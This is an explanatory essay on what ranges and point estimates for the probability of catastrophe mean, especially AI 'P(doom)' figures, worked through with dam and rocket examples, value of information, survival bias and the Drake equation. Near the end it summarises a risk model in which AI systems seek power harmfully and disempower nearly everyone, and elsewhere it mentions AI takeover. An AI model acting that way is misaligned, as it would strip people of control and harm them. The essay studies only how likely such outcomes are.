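# Point estimates, ranges and "who knows?": stating and acting on an uncertain probability of catastrophe

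## What a range around a probability can mean

The probability of a catastrophe is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how likely it is. Insurers estimate the probability of house fires and car crashes by counting past cases, but this method fails for a disaster that has happened only once or twice, or never. People then answer with a single number (a point estimate), a range such as 10–90%, or "nobody knows". Probability theory and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, deal with how to interpret these answers and act on them. These questions have come up over particle colliders, nuclear reactors, spacecraft, climate change, asteroids and, most publicly in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI).

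People who worry about AI use "P(doom)" to mean someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. The term probably dates from a 2009 online comment, and few people outside a small circle used it before 2023. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a workshop near San Francisco where participants introduced themselves with their names and their P(doom).

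### Some answers to one question

In an August 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin asked Jan Leike for his P(doom). Leike then led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that he did not find the question very useful, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on "any actual property of the world". He added that an accurate figure would have to account for a huge number of ways the future could go. Wiblin then offered his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give the same range. Lists of P(doom) values now show Leike at 10–90%.

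Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI in June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. His own impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% after taking into account the people who disagree with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports only the lower figure.

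Others decline to give a number. In February 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said only that the risk was above zero and worth careful research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also went no further than "above zero" in October 2025, adding that the risk is big enough to take seriously. Almost anyone could agree that the risk is above zero, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who puts it below 0.01%. The more informative part of Hassabis's and Altman's answers is their view that the risk deserves research and should be taken seriously.

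In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if someone builds superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He offered the number as a statement of his personal uncertainty. In June he had told Reed (2026) that the AI companies' plans for controlling such a system could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. 50% is a natural way to express that view as a number.

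Hinton's first figure and Irving's are close, Leike's range covers both, and Hassabis and Altman gave no figure. These answers alone don't show who is more worried, or whether any of these people disagree. That depends on what each was giving a probability of, and on what a probability is.

### Chance and credence

Suppose someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. Before the toss, the 50% probability of heads is a chance, a fact about the coin and how it is tossed. Coins tossed this way land heads about half the time, whatever anyone believes. Once the coin is under the hand, nothing random remains, but an onlooker would still say 50%. That number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who peeks will have a different credence from someone who doesn't, even though the coin hasn't changed since it landed.

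Randomness and ignorance often come mixed. Take a bent coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with no hint as to which. Its chance of heads is a fixed number that the onlooker does not know. Statisticians call an unknown quantity like this a parameter; here it will go by the name of chance parameter, and the onlooker's beliefs about it (half on 20%, half on 80%) form a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. The credence in heads on the next toss is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how plausible each one is:

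P(heads) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

If the possible values θ are continuous with density f(θ), the sum becomes an integral, P(E) = ∫ θ f(θ) dθ. The onlooker therefore has the same credence for a single toss of the bent coin as for one of the fair coin, despite knowing much more about the fair coin.

A P(doom) is a credence, and most of the uncertainty in it seems to come from ignorance. People do not know how hard it is to control a very capable AI system, but that difficulty does not vary randomly. Some of the uncertainty is about choices that nobody has made yet. Leike's main complaint about the P(doom) question was that the outcome is still "so much up in the air" and depends a good deal on what people do.

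### The event, the period and the conditions

A probability estimate depends on which outcome it is for. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave two numbers in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported: about 50-50 for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and 10–20% for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. These were estimates for different outcomes, not a range for one. He explained in a note from the same spring that the larger figure covers every way humanity might irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, including extinction. Lists that include only his "50%" therefore mix it with other people's estimates of extinction alone.

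The choice of event can easily matter more than the differences between people. Marcus finds it hard to construct a realistic story in which every human dies, but he thinks an incident that kills 1% or more of the population is much more likely. According to the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, the same experts in one forecasting study put 3% on an existential catastrophe from AI and 12% on a catastrophe. The event is less clear when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure Axios prints beside Hinton's estimate for human extinction. Forecasters who want to be able to score an answer define the event more precisely. One of their definitions of existential catastrophe requires either extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the world's population below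 a million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for a million years.

PauseAI warns that people often also leave out the period a probability covers. A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^10 and 1 − 0.99^100), so two people who agree about the yearly risk can seem to disagree widely if one means a decade and the other a century.

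Estimates can also differ because they assume different conditions. Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence. A listener who accepts it, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone will do so in the period of interest, should have an overall credence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, plus whatever risk comes from weaker systems. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, gave an estimate of about 20% in 2023. His inputs included an even chance that AI reaches human level within a decade and a better than even chance that the technology then turns, or people turn it, against humanity at scale. So his 20% and Irving's 50% might come from much the same opinion. Some estimates also include how humanity responds to the danger. The founder of PauseAI explains that the remaining 60% in his own estimate consists largely of "we can pause". Someone who shared his view of the technology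 but assumed no pause would have to give a higher number.

AI Impacts, a research group that keeps another such list, therefore records exactly what each person was estimating. It also asks readers to treat each entry as a glimpse of someone's thinking at one moment.

### Why a range is puzzling

Even if speaker and listener agree on all this, a range around the probability of a one-off catastrophe raises a difficulty that a range for a planet's mass does not. The planet has a definite mass, and a better telescope may show whether it lies inside the range. But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so no later observation can show that its probability was 37%. In hindsight the only possible values are 0 and 1, and both lie outside 10–90%. And since a credence already expresses uncertainty about the event, it is not obvious what a range around that credence expresses uncertainty about.

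A range around a probability can mean several different things. Aryeh Englander, who was then writing a dissertation on estimating P(doom), discussed the options in a comment under Marcus's essay. He leaned towards a distribution over the probability, noted that others prefer a point estimate, an interval or imprecise probabilities, and said that the pros and cons were still unclear to him.

Suppose Vera is the chief engineer for a new type of rocket. A journalist asks her for the probability that the rocket will be lost on its first flight, which has a fixed date and payload. She answers "10–90%".

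### Five things Vera might mean

**An unknown loss rate.** Vera may think that rockets of this type have some long-run rate of loss, and be 90% sure that it lies between 10% and 90%. Her range is then a credible interval, which contains a stated share of a second-order distribution. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, risk analysts with a background in nuclear power, worked out this idea in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They reserved "frequency" for how often something would happen in repeated trials, and "probability" for the analyst's state of knowledge. On their account, an analyst who does not know how often a reactor's core would be damaged should give a curve that shows how plausible each frequency is. They called this format "probability of frequency".

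If this is what Vera means, she still has a single credence in the loss of the first flight, which is the average of her distribution, but the journalist cannot work it out from the range alone. Suppose she puts 5% of her belief below 10% and 5% above 90%. Her average is lowest, at about 13.5%, when the bottom 5% is on a rate of zero, the middle 90% on a rate of 10% and the top 5% barely above 90%. The mirror image gives the highest average, about 86.5%. Her credence could be anywhere between the two, so taking the midpoint means guessing the shape of her distribution.

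The journalist can infer that Vera will learn something about the second flight from the first. Suppose she finds every loss rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, so 80% of her belief lies between 10% and 90%. Her probability of losing the first rocket is 50%. If that rocket is lost, her probability of losing the second rises to 67%, so before either flight she should put the probability of losing both at one in three. An engineer who knew the rate was exactly 50% would put that probability at one in four, and would learn nothing about the rate from a crash.

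Rocket launches can be repeated, but humanity can build its first superintelligence only once. Kaplan and Garrick allow the repeated trials to be imaginary, so one can picture a thousand civilisations in our position and ask what fraction of them suffer a catastrophe. The answer depends on what "our position" includes. If the civilisations are exact copies down to the last atom, and nothing in physics is random, they all have the same outcome and the fraction is either 0 or 1. To get anything in between, the speaker has to say which details vary between the copies. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician who denied that chances exist outside people's heads, proved in the 1930s that if the order of an endless series of trials makes no difference to a believer, the believer's credences about the series behave exactly as if there were an unknown chance. His theorem doesn't justify speaking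 of an unknown chance for a single event that belongs to no such series. A credible interval around P(doom) can still make sense, but only after somebody has described the model that contains the parameter.

**A belief with no exact value.** Perhaps Vera has no distribution over loss rates. Her evidence does not support any one number, and the most accurate description of her belief is the whole set of probabilities from 10% to 90%. She favors none of them over the others. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence.

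The difference would show if she could buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if the rocket is lost. With an average of 50%, she should buy it for anything under £50 and sell it for anything over. With an imprecise credence, on the usual account, she is committed to buying only below £10 and to selling only above £90. Between those prices, her beliefs do not determine whether she should trade. She also cannot say whether losing the rocket is more likely than heads on a fair coin, but she does not think the two equally likely. If she did, raising the prize on heads from £100 to £101 would make her prefer to bet on heads, and it does not. The journalist who reports "about 50%" has misquoted her. He may still conclude that she thinks the loss of the rocket more likely than a double six, which has a probability of about 3%.

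Economists had a related idea earlier. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can measure a probability, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with them. Many economists now call uncertainty in this sense "ambiguity", and the common dislike of it "ambiguity aversion". Knight observed that a businessman facing it still makes an estimate, and even estimates how far he can trust it. John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, arguing that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot be ranked. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it, which can grow while the probability stays the same. In a 1937 article,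 he wrote that no calculation could yield a probability for such things as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but he added that people still have to act. Hassabis and Altman, with their "above zero", are not far from this position, though neither said whether he meant that no number exists or that he would rather not give his.

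**The range may be a forecast of her own opinion.** Vera may have a definite credence today, say 30%, and expect it to change when the engines are tested next month. If the test goes well she will say 10%, and if it goes badly 90%. If she is coherent, her present credence equals the average of the credences she might hold after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She must therefore think there is a 25% chance that the test goes badly, since 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. If she thought a bad result more likely than that, her credence should already be above 30%. The journalist may infer that it is worth calling back in a month.

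A range of this kind needs a date and some idea of what would change the estimate. Philosophers call a credence resilient if it is unlikely to change. Katja Grace, an AI forecaster whom Marcus quotes approvingly, once took an audience through a long calculation that ended at 19%. She was honest about the estimate's low resilience, telling them not to give it much weight because she might change it the next day. Leike's remark about his mood describes a different sort of change. His mood isn't evidence in the way a test result is, and his number would keep changing however long he waited.

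The range may instead reflect **disagreement among colleagues**. Vera may not want to share a view of her own, and so reports the review board's estimates, the lowest of which is 10% and the highest 90%. Each member may hold a precise and firm opinion, and Vera's own credence might lie outside the range. The journalist learns that the evidence has not brought the board to agreement, and that another engineer would have given him a different answer.

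Hinton has two numbers because he takes this kind of disagreement seriously. His own reading of the evidence puts the probability above 50%, but he arrives at 10–20% when he counts other informed people's readings as evidence too. Which number to use depends on the question. Someone collecting independent opinions would want the first, and someone asking what Hinton believes all things considered would want the second. A summary of a group's answers also depends on how it is calculated. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers on a question of this kind, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

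**A refusal to be confident.** The last possibility is the most modest. Vera may have meant only that she would object if the newspaper called the flight either safe or doomed.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote something like this in August 2022 about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that an AI takeover would or would not follow, by which he meant odds under 10% or over 90%. He was describing which opinions he found unreasonable in that scenario and did not give his own probability, but at least one list of P(doom) values has turned this into "Karnofsky: 10–90%". His criticism doesn't apply to someone at 12% or someone at 85%, though the two might well disagree about nearly everything that matters.

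The range in Leike's interview seems to belong here too. Wiblin said that he had not spent much time trying to pin his number down. It was high enough to make lowering it very important, but not so high that there was no hope, and its exact value between those extremes would hardly affect what he did from day to day. Nobody mentioned a chance parameter, a set of probabilities or a panel of experts. Leike's comment about his mood leaves some room for reading the range as a forecast of his own opinion, but a listener who takes it as a 90% credible interval is assuming a confidence level that Leike did not state. A journalist who takes Vera's refusal as a measurement is also adding something she did not say. If he rings her again and presses for a single number, she may well say 20% without having changed her mind.

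## When the width of the range changes a decision

For some decisions, Vera's 20% would be enough. An insurer who must price the first flight today, and who will never deal with her rockets again, needs only her average, because how sure she is of it makes no difference to the price. An insurer who might cover fifty flights, or could wait for the engine test, has reason to ask how wide her range is and what would narrow it.

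### One choice, made once

Suppose a town lies below a dam and must decide before winter whether to strengthen the dam. Strengthening it would cost £2 million and rule out a collapse. A collapse would cost £100 million.

Suppose there are two dams. The old dam is of a type that engineers have watched for generations, and they know it has a 1% chance of collapsing this winter. The new dam has an unusual design. The engineers think the design is 90% likely to be sound, in which case the dam cannot collapse, and 10% likely to be flawed, in which case the dam has a 10% chance of collapsing this winter.

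Call the chance parameter t. For any given t, the expected loss from leaving a dam alone is 100t, in millions of pounds. When nobody knows t, the town has to average over its possible values:

expected loss = E[100t] = 100 × E[t]

The 100 comes outside the average because the loss is proportional to t. For the new dam, E[t] is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected loss is £1 million, the same as for the old one. Strengthening would cost twice what it saves, so a town that minimises its expected cost would leave both dams alone. It would strengthen a dam only if the mean of t were above 2%.

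The same holds for anyone who maximises expected utility, which means choosing the option whose outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probabilities. Some decision rules instead give extra weight to the worst plausible value of t, which can lead to different decisions for the two dams. The result also requires that what is at stake not depend on t. If strengthening works only half the time on a flawed dam, it saves just £0.5 million at the new dam, although the mean of t is still 1%.

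In *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), Henry Kyburg argued that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually". He imagined someone who is unsure which of several probability functions is correct, and who averages the value of each act over the functions as well as over the states of the world. The two sums combine into one, so the advice is the same as if the person had averaged the probabilities first. A clever bettor could exploit someone whose credence differed from that average. Kyburg's example is an even-money bet that a possibly loaded die will show a two on its tenth roll. The bet depends on that roll alone, so the long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to it.

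Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, admitted in 1954 that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. According to Kyburg, Savage thought this feeling was useful only when someone's probabilities contradict each other, in which case they should revise the ones they feel less sure of. The philosopher Brian Skyrms disagreed, arguing in 1980 that a correct description of belief needs second-order probabilities, partly because they help to describe how beliefs change. Someone might be almost certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50% but have little confidence in an 80% probability that a woman in a blue suit will wear a blue tie, so new evidence should change the second probability more easily.

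I don't think Kyburg and Skyrms conflict over the dam. The average is enough to decide what to do this winter, but it doesn't show what the engineers would think next winter. Kyburg himself acknowledged that looking only at the averaged probabilities may lose information.

The 90% and 10% in the second-order distribution describe doubt about the dam, not doubt about what the engineers believe. Uchii (1973) proved that a coherent person must be certain of their own present credence.

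*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper from the same decade as Kyburg's, questions why the 90% should be exact if t is so uncertain. Doubt about a second-order probability seems to call for a third-order one, and so on. The series must stop either at a definite probability, which then needs defending, or at one with no exact value, which makes the expected result of each option an interval. Suppose the engineers will say only that the probability of a flaw is between 5% and 30%. The expected loss without protection is then between £0.5 million and £3 million. The £2 million price of protection lies inside that interval, so a town with this imprecise credence can't decide by averaging.

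### Paying to find out

Now suppose the town can survey the dam before it decides, and the survey reveals t exactly. At the new dam, the survey has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, in which case the town spends £2 million on strengthening. Otherwise the town spends nothing and faces no danger. Its expected cost falls from £1 million to £0.2 million, so it should be willing to pay up to £0.8 million for the survey. At the old dam, the survey would only confirm the 1% that the engineers already know, so the town should pay nothing for it.

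This £0.8 million is the value of information, the amount by which the town expects its decision to improve if it learns t first. When the mean of t is too low to justify protection, the value of learning t exactly is

E[max(0, 100t − 2)]

In words, the value of knowing t is the average, over the whole distribution, of what protection would save beyond its price, counting zero wherever protection would not be worth buying. A wide range does not guarantee that a survey is valuable. If t were either 0.5% or 1.5%, the dam would be three times as likely to collapse at the higher value, but the town would not buy protection in either case, so knowing t would be worth nothing to it.

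Real surveys are imperfect. Suppose this one detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm at 10% of sound dams. An alarm increases the probability of a flaw from 10% to 47%, and the mean of t to 4.7%, so the town strengthens the dam. If there is no alarm, the mean falls to about 0.24% and the town does nothing. With these error rates, the survey is worth £0.46 million. If it raised false alarms at half of all sound dams, an alarm would raise the mean only to 1.5%. The town would not strengthen the dam whatever the result, so it should not buy the survey, even though the survey gives some evidence about the flaw.

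In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), Judea Pearl argued that being unsure of a probability means knowing of conditions that might well hold and would change the estimate substantially if they did. He agreed that someone forced to make a single bet should use the average. In an example he took from de Finetti, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. With hypothetical numbers, the chance varies from 40% to 70% and averages 53%. Once the bettor hears that the star will play and that rain is forecast, the average rises to about 56% and the spread narrows.

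Pearl concluded that second-order probabilities need no separate notation, because a model of what the match depends on already contains the spread. The difficulty is choosing what goes into the model. De Finetti had warned that a careful choice of conditions could produce any spread around the same average. If a model of a coin toss includes enough physics, for instance, the probability of heads will be close to 0 or 1 under every condition. Pearl proposed leaving out the effects of the event itself. For example, a bell that rings only after the coin lands heads would reveal the result, but knowing that the bell exists doesn't make anyone less sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads.

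The useful range for the town is narrower than any of these. It covers how far the estimate might move based on what the town can learn before it has to choose. Two engineers might report different ranges for the same dam because one is thinking of next month's survey and the other of everything anyone could ever discover about the rock.

### A hundred winters

A dam has to stand for many years, and the old dam's 1% yearly risk of collapse comes to about 63% over a century. Suppose now that even a sound design carries some danger, so the new dam's yearly risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and the engineers think the two equally likely. The mean risk for the first year is still 1%, but the risk over a century is about 10% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, an average of about 47%.

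The difference can reverse a decision. If protection for the whole century cost £50 million, the town should buy it for the old dam, where the expected loss is £63 million, but not for the new one, where the expected loss is £47 million. Here the uncertainty about the new dam's yearly rate is a reason to spend less.

This happens because a dam can collapse for the first time only once. At 1.9% a year, it will probably have gone well before the century ends, so the high rate does little further damage in the later decades. At 0.1%, it gains a good chance of standing throughout. In mathematical terms, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − t)^n, a curve that falls steeply as t rises from zero and then flattens out. Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex. The average of its heights at two points is greater than its height at their midpoint, so an uncertain t gives better odds of survival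 than a known t with the same mean. For one year the curve is a straight line and the advantage disappears. For two years the advantage equals the variance of t, a standard measure of its spread:

E[(1 − t)²] = (1 − E[t])² + Var(t)

Because of the same term, Vera's uncertainty about the loss rate raises the probability that she will lose both rockets by 1/12, and raises the probability that she will lose neither by the same amount.

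The result depends on the yearly risk being unknown but the same every year. If the risk jumped at random between 0.1% and 1.9%, independently each winter, the chance of collapse within a century would be back at 63%.

The new dam's advantage grows with time, because the longer it stands, the more likely it is to have the low rate. Over 1,000 years the new dam has about an 18% chance of survival and the old one about 0.004%. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) applies the same mathematics to promised rewards that might never arrive. With one convenient distribution of rates, the chance that a reward survives for a time T is exactly 1/(1 + kT), where k is the mean rate. A mean of 1% a year then gives an even chance of surviving a century. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) gives a parallel result for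 interest rates, which also compound from year to year.

One reader of *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Weitzman's result to argue that humanity's life expectancy is enormous if it has a better than even chance of reaching a state in which it is safe for a very long time, whatever the dangers along the other paths. The argument is valid for an average, but civilisation might still end quite soon if humanity doesn't reach that state.

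### What quiet years teach

After fifty winters without a collapse, the engineers should have a new estimate for the dam with two possible rates. It had a 95% chance of lasting that long at 0.1% a year, and only a 38% chance at 1.9%. They began with the two rates equally likely, so Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, now gives the lower rate 71% and the higher rate 29%. The estimate for the next winter is

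0.71 × 0.1% + 0.29 × 1.9% ≈ 0.62%

For the old dam the estimate is still 1%, because the engineers knew its rate from the start and fifty quiet winters gave them no reason to change it. A town that pays £0.8 million a year for temporary protection could therefore be right to stop paying at the new dam and wrong to stop at the old one, although both dams began with the same estimate and have the same record. This holds only if the new dam was exposed during those winters. If the protection would have prevented any collapse, fifty winters without one are no evidence about t.

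The concrete has not grown any stronger during those fifty years. Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, makes the same point about things whose expected future grows longer as they age, such as books that stay in print. He shows that a constant, unknown danger is enough to produce this pattern, which people often attribute to declining danger. If every yearly rate from zero up to some maximum is equally plausible at the start, then after a long enough run of T quiet years the estimated risk is close to 1/T a year. With a maximum of 10%, for example, the estimate starts at 5% and falls to about 1.9% after fifty years.

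The shape of the starting distribution matters a good deal. Someone certain that the rate is at least 0.1% can never bring the estimate below that, however long the dam stands. Someone with a large body of other evidence will barely change their estimate. Ord gives the example of human mortality. We have records of millions of lives, so one more person reaching a given age hardly changes our view of mortality.

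The same arithmetic applies to mixed populations. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) uses a mixture of two constant rates to predict how long search queries stay popular. The short-lived queries drop out first, so the average rate among the rest falls. But early experience can mislead when some members of the population age. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) combines a constant danger with one that grows over time, and the average danger among the survivors falls at first but eventually rises. If the new dam might have steel that slowly corrodes, fifty winters without a failure are weaker evidence about the next fifty than the calculation with two constant rates suggests.

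### When only survivors can look

Nobody could look back on a catastrophe that had killed everyone, so we can't count past cases as we can with collapsed dams. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that this undermines any inference from Earth's long survival to a low risk. Even if some cosmic disaster typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask about it would be living in a region that had so far escaped. On this view, fifty years without an extinction should not change the estimate of its probability.

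Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that life sometimes survives. In their example, each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of the periods that life survives, only one in eleven contains an eruption. The survivors' records would therefore understate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

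Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that arithmetic but denies that a survivor should multiply the recorded frequency by 5.5. Life would have had about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting twenty periods if the true chance of an eruption were 50%, compared with about 18% if it were one in eleven. A long history is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this exactly cancels the distortion in the record. A survivor who knows how deadly eruptions are and has a long enough record should expect the true chance to be close to the recorded frequency.

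Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's history from a planet where extinction is impossible. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so for her its survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should lead them to different estimates of the danger.

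Thomas acknowledges that the weak point is Jill's assumption that she should match her credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world reject this assumption. I still find the comparison with Jill persuasive, and unless one accepts such a theory, there is little reason to ignore the years without a catastrophe. If Thomas is right, the fall from 1% to 0.62% also holds for a danger that nobody would survive.

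It is safer to use evidence that is not biased by our own survival, and Tegmark and Bostrom looked for some. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, though this could have happened without harming Earth. For disasters that would spread at the speed of light, they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that these disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They cite an estimate that particle collisions in nature are at least a thousand times more frequent than comparable ones in accelerators, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. That figure depends on the model behind it being right.

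Their bound does not cover disasters that only a new technology makes possible. The record of years without such a disaster begins when the technology appears, so it may be very short.

### A hundred dams of one design

Uncertainty about t also matters when many sites share the same t. Suppose a country has a hundred dams, and the original numbers apply over a single winter. If all the dams are of the old type, each has a separate 1% chance of collapse. If they are all of the new type, there is a 10% chance that they all have the flaw, which gives each a 10% chance of collapse, and a 90% chance that none has it. The expected number of collapses is one in either case.

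| | Old design, known 1% | New design, shared flaw possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of collapses | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no collapse | 37% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 9.8% |

If each collapse does the same damage and the government cares only about the expected total, it should be indifferent between the designs. But the fifth collapse in a winter may well do more damage than the first, because the rescue teams are already busy or the insurer has run out of money. A government that can cope with up to four collapses is about 28 times as likely to be overwhelmed with the new design as with the old one. Building more dams does not help. If there are a thousand, the share that collapse will be close to 1% with the old design, but either zero or close to 10% with the new one.

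If the first accident would end everything, the comparison reverses and favors the new design. The risk of at least one accident is 63% with the old design and 10% with the new one. Clustering puts more of the accidents into the same bad worlds, where any after the first make no difference. Comparing the designs therefore requires knowing whether later accidents add to the harm, as well as whether the risks are shared.

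One advantage of a shared flaw is that evidence about one dam applies to the others. Since a sound dam of the new type cannot collapse, a single collapse would prove that all the others are flawed. The estimate for each of them would rise from 1% to 10%, making them all worth strengthening. A collapse among the old dams would not change the estimate for the rest. The country might therefore build a few new dams and watch them before building the other ninety, as long as it can survive losing one.

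### Buying time

Delay can be worthwhile if it will bring knowledge, even when the present estimate would not change what the town does today. Pearl discusses a medical case from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which a patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of such patients have stomach cancer. The doctor may be unwilling to decide on an endoscopy, an examination with a camera, until the patient has answered more questions. The probability may still be 10% afterwards, but the doctor may then go ahead because nothing else the patient could say would change it much.

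Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer anything. The doctor is no surer of the 10% for this patient than for the others before their interviews. But the refusal removes any reason to delay the decision in the hope of better information.

The town can calculate what such a delay is worth. Suppose the new dam has no water behind it yet, and nobody can strengthen the wall once the reservoir is full. Filling the reservoir now without strengthening the wall has an expected cost of £1 million, and strengthening it first costs £2 million. The town could instead wait a year for a perfect survey, at a cost of £0.3 million in lost water, and strengthen the wall only if the survey finds a flaw. The total expected cost would then be £0.5 million. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Waiting would waste £0.3 million at the old dam.

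The reservoir may already be full, however, so that the danger continues while the survey goes on. Suppose that the town can still strengthen the wall, and that a flawed dam has a 10% chance of collapse every winter from now on. Strengthening today costs £2 million. If the survey takes one winter, the expected cost of waiting is £1 million from a possible collapse, plus £0.18 million for strengthening the dam if it turns out to be flawed and is still standing. The total of £1.18 million makes waiting the better choice. If the survey takes two winters, the total is about £2.06 million, and the town should strengthen now. (These figures treat a pound next year as worth the same as a pound today.)

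Money spent on protection can be irreversible too, so irreversibility is not always an argument for caution. If the builders would refund the £2 million after a clean survey, the town should strengthen at once, at an expected cost of only £0.2 million, and face no danger while it waits. Delaying by one winter is attractive because there is no refund, but delaying by two is too expensive because a possible collapse could not be undone.

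None of this helps much if the town has no survey and only watches the dam. One quiet winter lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.1%, and only a collapse could raise it. Waiting becomes useful again if a flawed dam would leak or crack before it fails and someone is checking for those signs.

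## Turning many uncertain guesses into one number

The engineers got their 1% for the new dam by multiplying their guesses for the chance of a flaw and the chance that a flawed dam collapses. Estimates for events without precedent usually take more than two guesses. A forecaster may multiply a long chain of them or combine the answers of several experts. Either way, the forecaster needs a rule for summarising the guesses as one number, and when the guesses are very uncertain, the choice of rule can change the result severalfold.

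### What multiplication hides

For decades, astronomers have usually estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People who enter a best guess for each factor often get a large number, yet nobody has seen any aliens, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

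Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from using single values for factors that nobody knows. In their toy example, the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally plausible. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a product of one in a billion, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If one in a billion were the true figure, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10^−44. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

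The average number of civilisations in the simulation is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the average is a poor guide to a typical draw, since about 82% of draws give an expected number below 100 and half give fewer than nine. A few crowded galaxies, with up to 51,200 civilisations, pull the average up.

If N is the expected number of civilisations, the chance of an empty galaxy is close to e^−N. Like the dam's chance of surviving a century, this is a convex curve, so uncertainty about N makes an empty galaxy more likely:

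average of e^−N ≈ 0.21, but e^−100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

The error was to average first and convert to a probability afterwards. The correct answer is also an ordinary mean, but of the probability that the question asks for.

Sandberg and colleagues then tried this with real guesses, building each synthetic estimate by picking one published value for every factor in the Drake equation. The mean estimate was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, yet 30% of the estimates were below one. Even this spread probably understates the uncertainty, since published guesses may cluster more closely than the evidence warrants. Sandberg and colleagues concluded from their own reading of the science that the uncertainty about how often life begins on a suitable planet covers at least 200 orders of magnitude.

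### The same method applied to AI

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. One entrant, a health economist, applied the Fermi paper's method to a chain of six steps adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps included that AI systems are hard to align, that some of them seek power in harmful ways, and that they go on to disempower nearly everyone. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI estimated how likely each step was. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six probabilities.

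The survey's risk estimate was 18.7% without allowing for uncertainty, while the essay's headline figure was about 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in a little over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, which gives very small numbers much more influence than they have in an ordinary average. The economist defended using it by arguing that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and compared using the ordinary mean to stocking trousers for the average customer, who has 1.97 legs.

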